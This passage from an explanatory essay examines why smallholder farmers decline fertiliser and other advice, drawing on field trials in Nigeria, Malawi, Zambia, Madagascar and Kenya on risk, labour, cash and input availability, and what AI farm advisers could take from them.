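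The trial also suggests testing an AI adviser by comparing the fertiliser doses it recommends to farmers with and without insurance. The payouts depended on the rain, so insurance didn't change the average profit from a bag of fertiliser. An adviser that maximises average profit will therefore recommend the same dose to both, while one that takes bad years into account should often recommend more to the insured farmer.

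This kind of insurance may pay nothing when a farmer's crop fails, because the weather station, some distance away, can still record a normal season. When the researchers later sold the insurance, 40 to 50% of farmers bought it at a price that just covered the expected payouts, but only 10 to 20% did at the highest prices, which also covered the insurer's costs. Farmers were more likely to buy if they or people they knew had received a payout, and less likely after a good season in which their insurance paid nothing.

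### Telling farmers how prices vary

A farmer can also lose money in a season of perfect weather if the price of maize falls. Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance* that extension services rarely tell farmers how much the return on fertiliser varies. Their paper was the first on a three-year trial with 792 farm households in northern Nigeria, and Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues (2023) give fuller results in *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice*.

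The researchers randomly divided 99 villages into three equal groups. Farmers in one group got the usual blanket recommendation of 120 kg of nitrogen per hectare, plus phosphorus and potassium. In another, extension agents used a program called Nutrient Expert to give each farmer a site-specific recommendation for her main maize plot, with advice on when and where to apply the fertiliser. They also told her what return to expect at the current maize price.

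Farmers in the remaining villages got the same advice and also saw the return at low, medium and high prices. The researchers took these from nine years of prices in the months after harvest. The table shows how both kinds of site-specific advice compared with the blanket recommendation after two years.

| Difference from blanket recommendation | Return at one price | Returns at a range of prices |
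|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen used (kg/ha) | 1.4 (not significant) | 11.3 |
| Farmers using at least three of four good fertiliser practices | 22 percentage points | 34 percentage points |
| Maize yield (kg/ha) | 173 | 380 |
| Net revenue (naira/ha) | 6,013 (not significant) | 20,515 |

Farmers who learned how much prices vary used more fertiliser. The 173 kg yield gain from advice with a single price was no longer statistically significant once Maertens and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. Advice with a range of prices raised net revenue by about 14%.

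The researchers suggest that farmers who expect too much from fertiliser are disappointed and stop using it, and that a warning prevents this. During the trial, net revenue in the villages with the blanket recommendation fell by 22% between 2016 and 2018, although yields rose slightly.

Trust is another possible explanation. The farmers who saw a range of prices also improved the timing and placement of their fertiliser more than other farmers did, though price information gave them no particular reason to. VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria* (2022) suggests that admitting uncertainty may have made the advice more credible. Whichever explanation is right, developers who leave out bad outcomes for fear of putting farmers off may be making a mistake.

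The gains were also largest where incomes were lowest. At the 10th percentile, net revenue was about 31,000 naira per hectare higher for farmers who saw a range of prices than for those given the blanket recommendation, but at the 90th there was no clear difference. This is encouraging, though it compares poor and good results across farms rather than bad and good years on the same farm. Oyinbo and colleagues call the overall effects small, and most farmers still used far less fertiliser than the program recommended.

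For a family that buys maize, years with high prices are the dangerous ones. Oyinbo and colleagues cite a study in Benin where farmers responded to greater price risk by planting more maize, probably to make sure they had enough to eat. An adviser that treats every household as a seller would instead recommend planting less maize when price risk rises.

### Where fertiliser pays in most years

Governments also use average returns to decide where to promote fertiliser. The usual test is an average return of 30%. One group of researchers proposed instead calling a place "robustly profitable" if fertiliser returned at least 30% in at least 70% of years, as one of them describes in The Conversation.

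IFPRI's *Profitability of climate smart soil fertility investment across sub-Saharan Africa* (2022) combined 21,000 observations from maize trials in 17 countries with weather and soil data to draw the map. It used a causal forest, a machine-learning method, to estimate how the effect of fertiliser differs from place to place. It then simulated returns under many combinations of weather and prices. In about 25% of locations, the new test gave a different result from the usual one.

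Suppose fertiliser returns 80% in six years out of ten and loses 40% in the other four. Its average return is 32%, so it passes the usual test, but it fails the 70% test because it pays off in only 60% of years. However, fertiliser that returned 35% in seven years out of ten and lost farmers everything they spent on it in the other three would pass the 70% test, despite an average loss of 5.5%. An adviser that used the 70% test would therefore also need to check the average return and the size of the losses in bad years.

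*Mapping the risky returns to smallholder fertilizer investments in Africa* (Gebrekidan, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the full range of returns at each location, including years when the crop fails. It finds that farmers in places with high average returns often face a substantial chance of losing money. It calls some of these places "risk traps", where crops respond well to fertiliser but buying it isn't attractive to a risk-averse farmer. A map of average profit would mark many of the same places as ideal for a fertiliser campaign.

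### Doses for cautious farmers

A recommendation for a single field can use the same idea. Asamoah (2026), in *Machine learning for fertilizer recommendation in Ghana*, trained a model on maize trials to predict a range of possible yields for each combination of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. For 14 sites, an optimiser searched 58,621 combinations. It drew 5,000 yields for each one, converted them to profits and scored the profits with a utility function.

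Asamoah compared a farmer who maximises average profit with a moderately risk-averse farmer and a strongly risk-averse one. The two risk-averse farmers gave extra weight to losses, which Asamoah defined as profits below $100 per hectare because farmers also have to pay for labour and equipment.

At seven of the 14 sites, the strongly risk-averse farmer got the same nitrogen dose as the one who maximises average profit, and at two others the dose was only 5 kg lower. At the remaining five it fell sharply. At one site in Amantin it dropped from 80 to 10 kg per hectare, and at both sites in Atebubu from 70 to 30. For the moderately risk-averse farmer, the nitrogen dose changed at only one site.

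Asamoah concludes that profit alone is a reasonable starting point, which seems fair for the sites where the dose hardly changed. But the result depends on how cautious the imaginary farmers are, and Asamoah chose their levels of caution for illustration. Those levels make sense only if the utility function raises profit to the power of 0.8 for the strongly risk-averse farmer, although the printed formula implies a different power. A farmer with that function would give up only about 5% of her average harvest to avoid the variable field at the start of this section, compared with 13% for the square-root function. A family that misses meals in bad years may well be more cautious than that.

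The optimiser also kept prices at their 2023 level. Its range of yields partly reflects differences between trials, which may not match how much one farmer's harvest varies from year to year. The results still show at which sites an adviser most needs to ask about risk. In Atebubu the farmer's answer could more than halve the dose, while in Kwadaso it would not change it.

### Refusals that have other causes

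Some farmers turn down fertiliser for reasons other than fear of a bad year. In *Weather risk*, Hurley, Koo and Tesfaye (2016) studied how weather affects the value of nitrogen and improved maize seed in sub-Saharan Africa. They attribute low use of these inputs partly to differences in the land. In some places the inputs don't help enough to cover their cost, which can be very high for a remote farmer.

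The map of robust profitability supports the same conclusion. Where fertiliser was never profitable, returns were most sensitive to soil acidity, so lime might help farmers there more than insurance would. An adviser that attributed their refusals to fear might recommend a smaller dose of fertiliser, even though fertiliser doesn't work on their fields.

Duflo and colleagues, who ran the Kenyan fertiliser trials, also doubt that risk explains why so many farmers use none. Farmers can buy fertiliser in small amounts, and a small dose adds little risk. This is a good argument for trying half a teaspoon on a few rows, where a farmer can lose very little.

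A cautious farmer may have reason not to buy fertiliser even if it pays off on average, because it tends to fail in the same dry years when food is short. Suppose she spends the value of 10 kg of maize on fertiliser. In four years out of five it adds 16 kg to her harvest, and in the fifth it adds nothing. She gains 6 kg in each good year and loses 10 kg in the bad one, an average return of 28%. Buying the fertiliser is worthwhile unless a kilogram of maize matters more than 2.4 times as much to her in the bad year as in a good one.

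Reducing the dose to a tenth would cut both the gains and the loss to a tenth, so the figure of 2.4 would stay the same. A family with stored grain or a steady wage will rarely face a difference that large, and for them the Kenyan argument holds. But for a family that would have to skip meals in the dry year, saying no could be reasonable.

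## Labour, cash and what can be bought

A farmer who accepts the risk of a bad year may still be unable to follow the advice. Everyone in the household may be busy planting, the cash may have run out months ago, or the nearest shop may not stock the product.

Shortages of labour, cash or goods to buy are constraints, and they need different remedies from a goal that the adviser ignores. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the farmer would follow the advice if she were given what she lacks. If she would spread a free bag of the recommended fertiliser on her maize, a constraint is stopping her. The barley growers of Wortej, in Ethiopia, said they wouldn't want fertiliser even for free, so a loan wouldn't have changed their minds.

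Labour is harder to classify. A family can nearly always find ten more days for a job by neglecting another, so advice that calls for more labour is rarely impossible to follow. Whether it is worth following depends on how much the family loses elsewhere.

### What a day of work is worth

Economists measure that loss with a shadow price, which is what one more unit of a scarce resource is worth to a household. Let V(T) be the most a household can get out of a season with T days of labour. The shadow price of a day is then

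V(T + 1) − V(T)

The household with 100 days of labour, for example, could reach a welfare of at most 141.4. With 101 days it could reach 142.1, so an extra day is worth about 0.7 points.

On a farm, the shadow price is usually the value of the extra crop from one more day of work, which Brummund and Merfeld (2017) call the shadow wage. They consider it a more reliable measure of what a family's time is worth than the market wage. The two would be equal if families could hire and sell labour freely, because a family would hire someone when a day's work on its farm added more than the wage, and work elsewhere when it added less. Smallholders often can't do either. Merfeld finds that they balance the value of labour across their own plots but, unlike larger farmers, don't balance it against the market wage.

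Suppose an adviser recommends a more careful way of planting maize. It takes ten extra days of work in the planting season and adds 120 kg to the harvest, worth 15,000 francs at the Burkina Faso price. At a labourer's wage of 1,000 francs a day, the extra work costs 10,000 francs, so the practice seems to pay.

But the family also has a second field to sow, where each day of work adds 14 kg of maize, worth 1,750 francs. It would hire someone for 1,000 francs, but it has no cash until harvest, so it has to take the ten days from the second field.

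| Value of a day's work (francs) | Cost of ten days | Net gain from the practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (family labour is free) | 0 | 15,000 |
| 600 (60% of the wage) | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 (market wage) | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,750 (this family, at planting) | 17,500 | −2,500 |

The practice stops being profitable once a day of labour is worth more than 1,500 francs. An adviser that used the market wage would recommend it, and the family would end up with less maize in total. Agri-SCHOLAR would rate the practice even higher, because it counts one day's wage per operation however long the job takes.

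A high shadow price is not typical, though. VoxDev's *How to value the time of the self-employed* (2025) describes an experiment in which farming households in Kenya could trade casual farm work for cash, cash for a ticket in a lottery for an irrigation pump, and casual farm work for the same ticket. Someone who would pay 100 shillings or work two hours for the ticket seems to value an hour at 50 shillings. Most people wanted much more cash per hour for the same work than their choices about the ticket implied.

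Agness, Baseler and colleagues (2025) traced the inconsistency in their experiment to the trades that involved cash. After correcting for it, they suggest valuing a self-employed person's time at 60% of the market wage. The uncorrected measures ranged from 40 to 100%.

So an adviser that valued farmers' time at the full wage would reject some practices that are good for the average Kenyan farmer. The more common mistake is to value their time too low. Agness and colleagues reviewed development research and found that most studies valued self-employed people's time at zero, which makes any laborious practice look better than it is. They also warn that time spent on work a person can do whenever they like should be valued lower than time spent on work that has to happen on a particular day. Most planting and weeding has to happen on particular days.

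### Rice intensification in Madagascar

The System of Rice Intensification (SRI) shows how a method can require little cash and still demand too much of poor families. Henri de Laulanié, a French priest in Madagascar, developed it in the 1980s. Farmers transplant rice seedlings very young, singly and far apart, weed early and often, and occasionally let the field dry out so that air reaches the roots. They need no new seed variety, fertiliser or pesticide. Organisations have since promoted the method in rice-growing countries around the world (Moser 2013, *The System of Rice Intensification*).

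*The Complex Dynamics of Smallholder Technology Adoption* (Moser and Barrett, 2003) cites three studies in Madagascar in which fields under the System of Rice Intensification (SRI) averaged 6.2 to 6.8 tonnes per hectare, against 2.0 to 3.4 tonnes for traditional methods. But SRI took 19 to 54% more labour. In one study, weeding accounted for 62% of the extra work and transplanting for 17%. Someone also had to visit the field every day to check the water.

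In 2000, Moser and Barrett surveyed 317 households in five villages where a local charity had taught SRI. Using a census of the same villages, they calculated that only 25% of farmers had ever tried it. Of those, 40% had given it up, with rates ranging from 19% to 100% across the villages.

The reported yields don't fit the obvious explanation that the extra work wasn't worth it. In another cited study, the median SRI farmer produced 52% more rice per day of work. If the method took about 36% more days, each extra day produced roughly three times as much rice as an average day under the old method. An adviser that maximised profit, with labour priced at the market wage, would have recommended SRI to almost everyone.

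The rice arrives at harvest, however, and many of these families had nothing to eat before then. Most Malagasy rice farmers don't grow enough to feed themselves. The hungry months fall in the main rice-growing season, when seasonal credit is largely unavailable, so poor families work in other people's fields for a daily wage. Households that relied on this work were much less likely to try SRI. Moser and Barrett's model represents this as a minimum amount of food that a family must have in every season. In the model, a family at that minimum gives up more than the wage for each day it spends on its own rice.

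Families with salaries could afford to try SRI and were more likely to do so, but they were also more likely to drop it. Moser and Barrett think these families' time was too valuable to spend on daily water checks and supervising hired workers. Households with more adults and children had more labour to spare and were more likely to continue.

Off-season potatoes spread much further than SRI, which needed labour at a bad time of year. In some of the villages, farmers could plant potatoes on their rice fields in the cool season. They had to buy seed and fertiliser, which SRI didn't require, but they did so just after the rice harvest, when they had both money and time. In Ambatovaky, 80% of households were growing off-season crops in 1999, and none had given them up.

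Lack of labour and cash is only part of the explanation. Farmers with more education were more likely to try SRI, as were those in villages with an extension agent. Some told the researchers they had tried it only to please the agent. The survey also can't separate the effects of hunger from those of timing, since a family that works in a neighbour's field at planting time might transplant its own rice too late for SRI to work well.

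The yields may be misleading too. Moser and Barrett suspect that skill and motivation account for much of the success of farmers who kept using SRI. BIGD's *System of Rice Intensification in Rural Bangladesh* reports yield gains of 14 to 25% in a large randomised trial, which is good but far from a doubling. If a farmer in Madagascar got 20% more rice for 36% more work, each extra day would produce only a little over half as much as an average day. Many people who gave up SRI may have found that the extra rice wasn't worth the extra work.

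### A loan that changed how families worked

An experiment in Zambia gives cleaner evidence that a lack of cash takes labour away from poor people's farms. In *Seasonal Liquidity, Rural Labor Markets, and Agricultural Production*, Fink, Jack and Masiye (2020) worked with 3,139 farmers in 175 villages. In randomly chosen villages, they offered families a loan of cash or food worth about $30 during the hungry season, at 4.5% interest a month, and more than 98% accepted.

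In the first year, families who were offered the loan did 25% fewer hours of paid work for other farmers. They worked about five more hours a week on their own land, and their harvests rose by 9%. The effects were largest for families with the least cash and food in reserve. Daily earnings for casual work rose by 17%, probably because fewer people were looking for it.

The extra harvest was worth about as much as the loan repayment, so the loans didn't make families rich. But families ate better in the hungry season, and when the researchers offered 937 households a second loan, only 18 refused. It is harder to explain why villages that received loans in both years didn't grow more in the second year than villages that never received any, even though their families still sold less labour.

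Many of these farmers already wanted to spend more time on their own fields and would have agreed with an adviser who told them to, but they needed food in the meantime.

### Who does the extra weeding

The dispute over conservation agriculture is partly about whose labour counts. The method's three principles are to disturb the soil as little as possible, keep it covered with crop residues or living plants, and rotate crops. Supporters say it raises yields, protects the soil and saves work.

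*Conservation agriculture and smallholder farming in Africa: The heretics' view* (Giller, Witter and colleagues, 2009) found unclear and inconsistent evidence that conservation agriculture benefits African smallholders. The practice had spread widely in the Americas, but farmers there relied heavily on herbicides and fertiliser.

According to *Which Principles Of Conservation Agriculture Contribute To The Desired Effects?*, the African Conservation Tillage Network's extract from the paper, skipping ploughing does save a farmer a great deal of work at a busy time. If she has no oxen, she may also be able to plant earlier and farm more land. But ploughing kills weeds. If she neither ploughs nor uses herbicides, the extra weeding can take more time than she saved.

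Who does the work also changes. Men usually do the ploughing and much of the heavy digging, and women do most of the hand weeding. In slides from a talk, Giller (2010) cites a doctoral thesis with data from Zimuto and Shamva, in Zimbabwe, showing that conservation agriculture without herbicides increased weeding and moved work from men to women.

Suppose conservation agriculture saves a husband ten days of ploughing but adds eight days of weeding for his wife. An adviser that values all household labour at a single price will count this two-day saving as an improvement, but she might not. If he is the one with the phone, her view may never reach the chatbot. The CGIAR Research Program on Maize's *Do women benefit from conservation agriculture?* explains that a lack of discussion in academic journals prompted CIMMYT staff to review the question.

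Supporters had two main replies. One was that a good layer of mulch smothers weeds, though Giller and colleagues found little published evidence beyond anecdotes. The other was that disappointing trials hadn't tested real conservation agriculture because they left out one of its parts. This argument has some merit, since the parts are meant to work together. But farmers also leave parts out when they lack labour or can't get herbicides or seed for cover crops, and a method that works only as a complete package is of little use to them. Some demonstrations, by contrast, favoured conservation agriculture by comparing plots that received the full package plus fertiliser and herbicide with ordinary plots that received neither.

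The critics' conclusion was narrower than their subtitle suggests. They thought most smallholders, who don't use herbicides, would save little or no labour in the short term, and that women might have more work. They thought savings were possible over a longer period and with herbicides.

That turns a shortage of labour into a shortage of cash. *A fourth principle is required to define Conservation Agriculture in sub-Saharan Africa* (2013) argued that smallholders are unlikely to benefit unless they also use fertiliser appropriately, which is another thing to buy.

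Herbicides also affect people who never asked for advice. Wageningen University & Research's reading list *Conservation Agriculture* describes a 2020 study by Bouwman, Andersson and Giller of rural Malawi, where weeding other people's fields is one of the main ways poor families get through the hungry season. If a herbicide replaces ten days of hired weeding, a labourer loses ten days' wages. An adviser with exactly the right objective for its user would still leave out that loss.

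### Soil tests and vouchers in Malawi

The Malawi voucher trial, with 2,034 households in 113 villages, also partly tests whether lack of cash was the constraint. Assefa and colleagues randomly assigned 40 villages to soil-test advice and 39 to the same advice plus a voucher. The other 34 got no voucher, and no advice until after the harvest.

A fertiliser company's field agents sampled soil from a plot the farmer chose. About a month later, the farmer received a two-page report listing which products to buy, how much to use and when to apply them. The voucher was worth as much as the government's fertiliser subsidy, which in Malawi covers one 50 kg bag of urea and one of a standard mixed fertiliser. But the farmer could spend it on any fertiliser at the nearest branch of a particular shop.

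At least 97% of farmers in the two advice groups reported receiving the recommendation. Of those who got advice alone, 81% found it easy to understand and 61% said they had followed it. Yet the advice alone changed neither how much fertiliser they used nor which products they chose.

The voucher made a large difference to the amount of fertiliser. The share of households using any on the tested plot rose from 70% to about 95%. But nearly all of the extra 30 kg per household was urea and the standard mix, in almost equal amounts, just like the government's package. Most households had received quite different advice:

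| Product | Households advised to use it | Used it, advice only | Used it, advice and voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixed fertiliser | 937 | 64% | 90% |
| Potassium product | 910 | 2% | 0% |
| Lime | 143 | 0% | 0% |
| Calcium ammonium nitrate | 97 | 25% | 11% |
| Urea | 94 | 67% | 94% |

Only 94 households were advised to use urea, but the voucher group bought a lot of it. Just under 2% of that group used exactly the recommended set of products, even ignoring quantities, yet 93% told an interviewer they had followed the recommendation. They may have meant that they had put fertiliser on the right plot, or they may have said so out of politeness. Either way, a chatbot that measured its success by asking farmers whether they had taken its advice would have recorded a 93% success rate.

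The trial doesn't show why farmers bought the usual products. Assefa and colleagues don't know what the shops had in stock, so perhaps nobody could buy potassium or lime. Twenty years of subsidies had also led farmers to believe that maize needs urea and the standard mix. And only 14% of those who used the voucher said it covered everything on their list.

The row for calcium ammonium nitrate is the most revealing, because the fertiliser supplies nitrogen, as urea does, and farmers could buy it with the voucher. If the shops stocked it, which is uncertain, farmers with money to spend turned down a close substitute for urea because it was unfamiliar. The row also covers only 97 households.

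Assefa and colleagues believe that harvests would have risen further if farmers had also corrected the shortages of potassium and phosphorus, but this depends on the soil tests being right. They cite Schut and Giller (2020), who argue that soil varies so much within a single field, and tests are so imprecise, that advice for a particular field isn't reliable. Too few farmers followed the full recommendation for the trial to test whether it would have raised harvests further. The farmers who spent a limited voucher on nitrogen may have made a good choice.

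The trial also had no group that received the voucher without the advice. The product mix suggests that the advice added little, but only such a group could have shown this directly.

Households that received a voucher were also 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to use manure, fresh plant material or a local compost. Collecting and spreading these takes a lot of work, which families seem to have avoided once fertiliser was cheap. This may help the family this year but leave its soil worse off in ten years.

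### Why advice did more elsewhere

In Tanzania, Harou and colleagues (2022) did include a group with a voucher and no advice, and their results, as Assefa and colleagues describe them, were very different. Neither advice nor a voucher alone increased fertiliser use, but the two together did, because farmers needed to know what to buy and have the money to buy it. The recommended product was ammonium sulphate, because 92% of the plots were short of sulphur. Only 4% of farmers with just a voucher used it, compared with 50% of those who also had advice.

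Corral and colleagues (2020) found something similar in Mexico. Advice with a grant raised yields by 12 to 17%, while advice alone changed farmers' practices only modestly. In Ethiopia, by contrast, Ayalew and colleagues (2022) found that soil-test advice raised both fertiliser use and yields even though farmers received no money with it. Farmers came about 19 kg of nutrients per hectare closer to applying what their crops needed.

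Assefa and colleagues suggest that the Ethiopian advice worked because following it meant using more of products farmers already knew and could buy. In Malawi, most farmers would have had to switch to something new. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because half of the Tanzanian farmers switched to a product that almost nobody chose without advice. The Tanzanian shops must have stocked it, and the message was simple because nearly every farmer needed the same thing. The four trials also differ in crops, soils, prices and existing subsidies, so any explanation that fits all of them is partly a guess.

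Advice without money can still change how farmers use their time. In another trial in central Malawi, Nyondo and colleagues (2025) found that soil-test advice led more farmers to make compost, dig in crop residues and plant on time, but didn't change their fertiliser purchases. These practices were probably the useful part of the advice for a family with spare labour and no cash, but might not have been for one like the family with two fields to sow.

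### What an AI adviser can change

Users of AI advisers report the same obstacles. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services, including FarmerChat, that groups built in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar under the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) Initiative. The Gates Foundation funded the work. The research firm 60 Decibels then surveyed more than 800 farmers.

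The farmers liked the services, giving them an average net promoter score of about 60, compared with 46 for digital farm services worldwide. This score is the percentage of users who rate their willingness to recommend a service at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or below. But half of those who hadn't applied the advice said they couldn't get or afford the inputs.

That is half of the farmers who didn't act, not half of all users. The figure may still understate the problem for smallholders in general, because 30% of those surveyed had a degree, diploma or other higher qualification. It also combines two groups that need different help. Someone who can't afford a product might use less of it or take out a loan, but neither would help someone whose shop doesn't sell it. Collis and colleagues conclude that AI services need to tailor advice more closely to farmers' circumstances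 and connect farmers with other services.

The tailoring is mostly a software problem. A chatbot can ask how much a farmer can spend now, how many days the family has free this month and what the shop sells. It can't observe the shadow price of her time, but it can ask what a day of casual work pays and whether she could find such work tomorrow. VoxDev suggests both questions for surveys. The answers show when paid work is scarce and her time is therefore worth less, though a chatbot would also have to ask what else needs doing that week. Each question lengthens the call, since a caller to one of the AIEP phone services waits five to eight seconds for each reply.

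With those answers, an adviser can often find a plan that fits. If it has recommended 100 kg of calcium ammonium nitrate (26% nitrogen) and the shop has only urea (46%), it can suggest about 57 kg of urea, which supplies the same nitrogen. It can also tell a farmer what to buy first if she can't buy everything, or suggest a crop like the Malagasy potatoes, whose costs come when she has just sold her harvest.

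For potassium, however, the average recommendation in the Malawi trial was 52 kg per hectare, measured in the form used on fertiliser labels. The standard mix is 5% potassium, so a farmer would need about a tonne of the mix per hectare. Someone has to bring a potassium fertiliser to the shop, because rewording the advice won't make one available. In another Malawian study that Assefa and colleagues cite, farmers who were given cash and could buy inputs at a fair near their village invested much more in their farms than farmers given cash alone. Similarly, the Zambian families needed a lender, and a chatbot could at most have introduced them to one.

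An adviser that recommends only what a farmer can get today might never mention lime if the shop has none, even when her soil is so acid that fertiliser hardly works. She would get practical advice every year and never learn what was wrong with her field. It would be better to give her a plan for what she can buy now and tell her separately what she would gain from lime if she could get it.

The service should also record what farmers needed but couldn't buy. In Malawi, 910 households had a soil report recommending potassium, which would help a dealer decide what to order. If a chatbot had replaced those recommendations with urea without saying so, the dealer would have seen only that urea was selling well.

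## Differences between farms and what farmers know

An adviser can know exactly what a farmer can afford and what her shop sells but still be wrong about her land or how she farms it.

An AI adviser may lack data on how farms differ, such as the soil in each field, last year's crop and the distance to the nearest shop. Somebody could collect all of this, although that might cost more than it was worth. The adviser may also lack the farmer's practical skill in judging what to do as the season goes along. Farmers pick up much of this skill by working beside their parents and neighbours, and often nobody has written it down.

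If an app asked, a farmer could tell it that the lower end of her maize field floods in wet years. But she may also judge whether the soil is dry enough to plant by how it sticks to her hoe, and she might struggle to explain that to anyone not in the field with her. A language model that learned about farming from text may never have come across this method.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

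In *Peasant farming as improvisation*, the anthropologist Richards describes how villagers in central Sierra Leone grow rice on land they clear from fallow bush. The men consider how fire will spread when they fell the trees and shrubs, then leave the brush to dry for several weeks. They burn it in late March or early April, just as the first storms arrive. The right date varies from year to year because brush burns badly if it is still green or if a storm has soaked it. Some farmers light the fire a week or two early if they fear more rain.

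*Farming as a performance* (Glover) credits Richards with the idea that small-scale farming resembles a musical or theatrical performance. On this view, a field at harvest results from many adjustments, and the farmer may never have had a plan she could give someone else. An AI system that copied a good farmer's burning date from last year would have learned the wrong thing. *Essai sur la contribution de Paul Richards a la comprehension de l'agriculture* (Kalala, 1988) summarises Richards's practical conclusion that farming changes fastest when governments back improvements small farmers already want to make.

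Robert Chambers, a development researcher, was more concerned with how scientists choose their problems. Chambers and Ghildyal (1985) argue in *Agricultural Research for Resource-Poor Farmers* that the usual method, in which scientists develop a technology and then transfer it to farmers, favours farmers with plenty of resources. Part of the reason is where the scientists work. Bentley et al. (2010) point out in *Experimental By Nature* that research stations had flat, uniform land and workers who followed instructions faithfully, and few poor farmers have either.

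Work at the International Potato Center in Peru in the 1970s became a standard example of the alternative, which starts from the farmer's own account of the problem. Scientists there assumed that families were losing a lot of potatoes in storage. The families didn't consider shrivelled potatoes lost, because they ate them or fed them to animals. Their problem was that seed potatoes of the improved varieties grew long sprouts in the dark, which they had to pull off before planting. The scientists then worked with farmers on storing seed potatoes in indirect light, which keeps the sprouts short.

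James Scott wrote about practical knowledge in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), calling it *mētis*, a Greek word for cunning or practical skill. In the Malaysian village where he did his fieldwork, red ants were ruining the fruit on a mango tree. An elderly neighbour knew that a smaller black ant attacks them. He put out dried palm fronds so that black ants would lay eggs in the curled leaves, waited until the eggs were hatching, and leaned the fronds against the tree. The black ants got rid of the red ones. His method depended on knowing which ants lived behind that house.

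These are all success stories, so they don't show how often farmers' knowledge is right. Fires and ants also give quick results. A farmer can see the same day that a fire has gone out, but he could work a field for decades without learning that its soil was slowly becoming acidic.

### Why some farmers turn down hybrid maize

A refusal can also reflect ordinary facts that the adviser doesn't have. Suppose three farmers are deciding whether to plant hybrid maize. Amounts are in kilograms of maize, and the cost covers seed, fertiliser and the trouble of getting them to the farm.

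| Farmer | Extra harvest | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a shop, crop responds well | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Near a shop, crop responds poorly | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Far from a shop, crop responds very well | 900 | 950 | −50 |

The average extra harvest from hybrid maize is 567 kg, and the seed and fertiliser cost the equivalent of 300 kg of maize at the shop. An adviser working from those two numbers would recommend hybrid maize to everybody, but only a farmer who is near a shop and whose crop responds well would profit.

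Suri (2011) argues in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* that differences like these explain why many Kenyan farmers don't grow hybrid maize although it raises average profits dramatically. The working-paper version, Suri (2009), uses repeated surveys of maize-growing households between 1996 and 2004. It reports that the overall share using hybrid seed hardly changed, but at least 30% of households took it up or dropped it from one period to the next. About 90% had used it at some point, so few can have been unaware of it.

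Suri grouped the farmers by their history with hybrid seed and compared their yields. Farmers who switched had yields for both kinds of seed, which helped show how the gain from hybrid varied with a farmer's other results. Suri then used the model to estimate what the remaining farmers would have gained. The average gain was 60%, before the cost of getting the seed and fertiliser. Farmers who always used hybrid had good returns from it, while those who switched in and out had returns from it close to zero.

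Surprisingly, a small group of farmers who would have gained about 150% from hybrid seed never used it. They lived further from fertiliser sellers, roads and public transport than other farmers. Hybrid seed sold for the same price across the country, so sellers had no reason to carry it to remote villages. Suri concludes that, given these obstacles, farmers' choices were mostly rational.

That conclusion is convincing for the farmers who switched. It is less certain for those who never used hybrid, because the 150% gain is a model's estimate rather than a measurement of their harvests. Suri also shows that they lived further away but doesn't measure what the distance cost them, and the journey would have to be very expensive to cancel out a harvest two and a half times as large. Lack of credit didn't seem to be the explanation, since 41% of households had tried to borrow in 2004 and 83% of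 those succeeded, though people who expected a refusal may not have asked.

The remote farmers needed a seller nearby, so an adviser wouldn't help them by accepting every refusal or by continuing to recommend hybrid seed. The farmers who switched in and out of hybrid seed might have needed a better variety. The adviser therefore has to ask why a farmer said no. It can't learn the answer from the harvests of farmers who already use hybrid seed, because in Suri's data those farmers weren't the ones with the most to gain.

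### Does advice for each field beat the blanket rate?

If farms differ this much, calculating a dose for each field ought to help. Nutrient Expert, the program that extension agents used in the Nigerian trial of price information, does this without a soil test. It relies on omission trials, in which researchers give one plot all the main nutrients and leave a single nutrient out of another. The dose of that nutrient is

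dose = (Yₐ − Yₛ) / AE

Here Yₐ is the yield with every nutrient, Yₛ is the yield with one left out, and AE is the extra grain from each kilogram of the nutrient. Rurinda, Zingore and colleagues calibrated the program with 735 of these trials in *Science-based decision support for formulating crop fertilizer recommendations in sub-Saharan Africa*. In Nigeria, nitrogen added an average of 2,400 kg of maize per hectare, and AE was 18 kg of maize per kilogram of nitrogen, which gives a dose of about 133 kg per hectare.

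The equation contains no prices, although the program also takes account of prices and the farmer's objectives. It also doesn't measure the soil in her field. It classes the field as low, average or high fertility and uses the trial results for that class, so it is less "site-specific" than the term suggests.

*Progress in research on site-specific nutrient management for smallholder farmers* (Chivenge, Zingore and colleagues, 2022) reviewed eight studies of this approach in rice and maize in sub-Saharan Africa. The last column shows income after paying for fertiliser.

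| Crop | Yield, compared with farmers' own practice | Yield, compared with blanket rate | Income per hectare, compared with blanket rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigated rice | +24% | +11% | +$339 |
| Rainfed maize | +69% | +4% | +$90 |

The 69% is a poor measure of what tailoring adds. It averages results from 17 sites in Nigeria and two in Ethiopia. At the Nigerian sites, the program recommended 133 kg of nitrogen per hectare to farmers who were using 60 kg, along with about three times as much phosphorus and potassium. A blanket recommendation to use more fertiliser could presumably have produced much of the gain.

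The comparison with the blanket regional rate is more informative, and for maize the difference is small. In the trials by Rurinda and colleagues, yields in Nigeria and Ethiopia were about the same whichever method set the dose. Farmers in Nigeria were still about $47 a hectare better off, because the program recommended 11 kg less phosphorus and 38 kg less potassium per hectare than the regional rate. Farmers in Tanzania ended up about $12 a hectare worse off.

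Advice alone helped rice farmers in Kano State, Nigeria, unlike farmers in the Malawi soil-test trial. Those who got advice from an app called RiceAdvice harvested 7% more and earned an extra $120 per hectare. Those who also received the recommended fertiliser harvested 20% more and earned an extra $275.

For cassava, Chivenge and colleagues found only one published evaluation, from Ghana and Togo. The crop used nutrients more efficiently than under the blanket rate and had a higher benefit-cost ratio. That is encouraging, but one study can't support advice for the many countries where cassava grows.

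### The trouble with soil tests

Many services start from a soil test, but Schut and Giller (2020) argue in *Soil-based, field-specific fertilizer recommendations are a pipe-dream* that a test can't support such precise advice. For a single composite sample, which mixes soil from several spots in a field, they calculated 90% confidence intervals for the recommended dose, allowing for sampling and laboratory errors. The intervals, in kg per hectare, were 86 to 186 for nitrogen, 0 to 58 for phosphorus and 38 to 114 for potassium.

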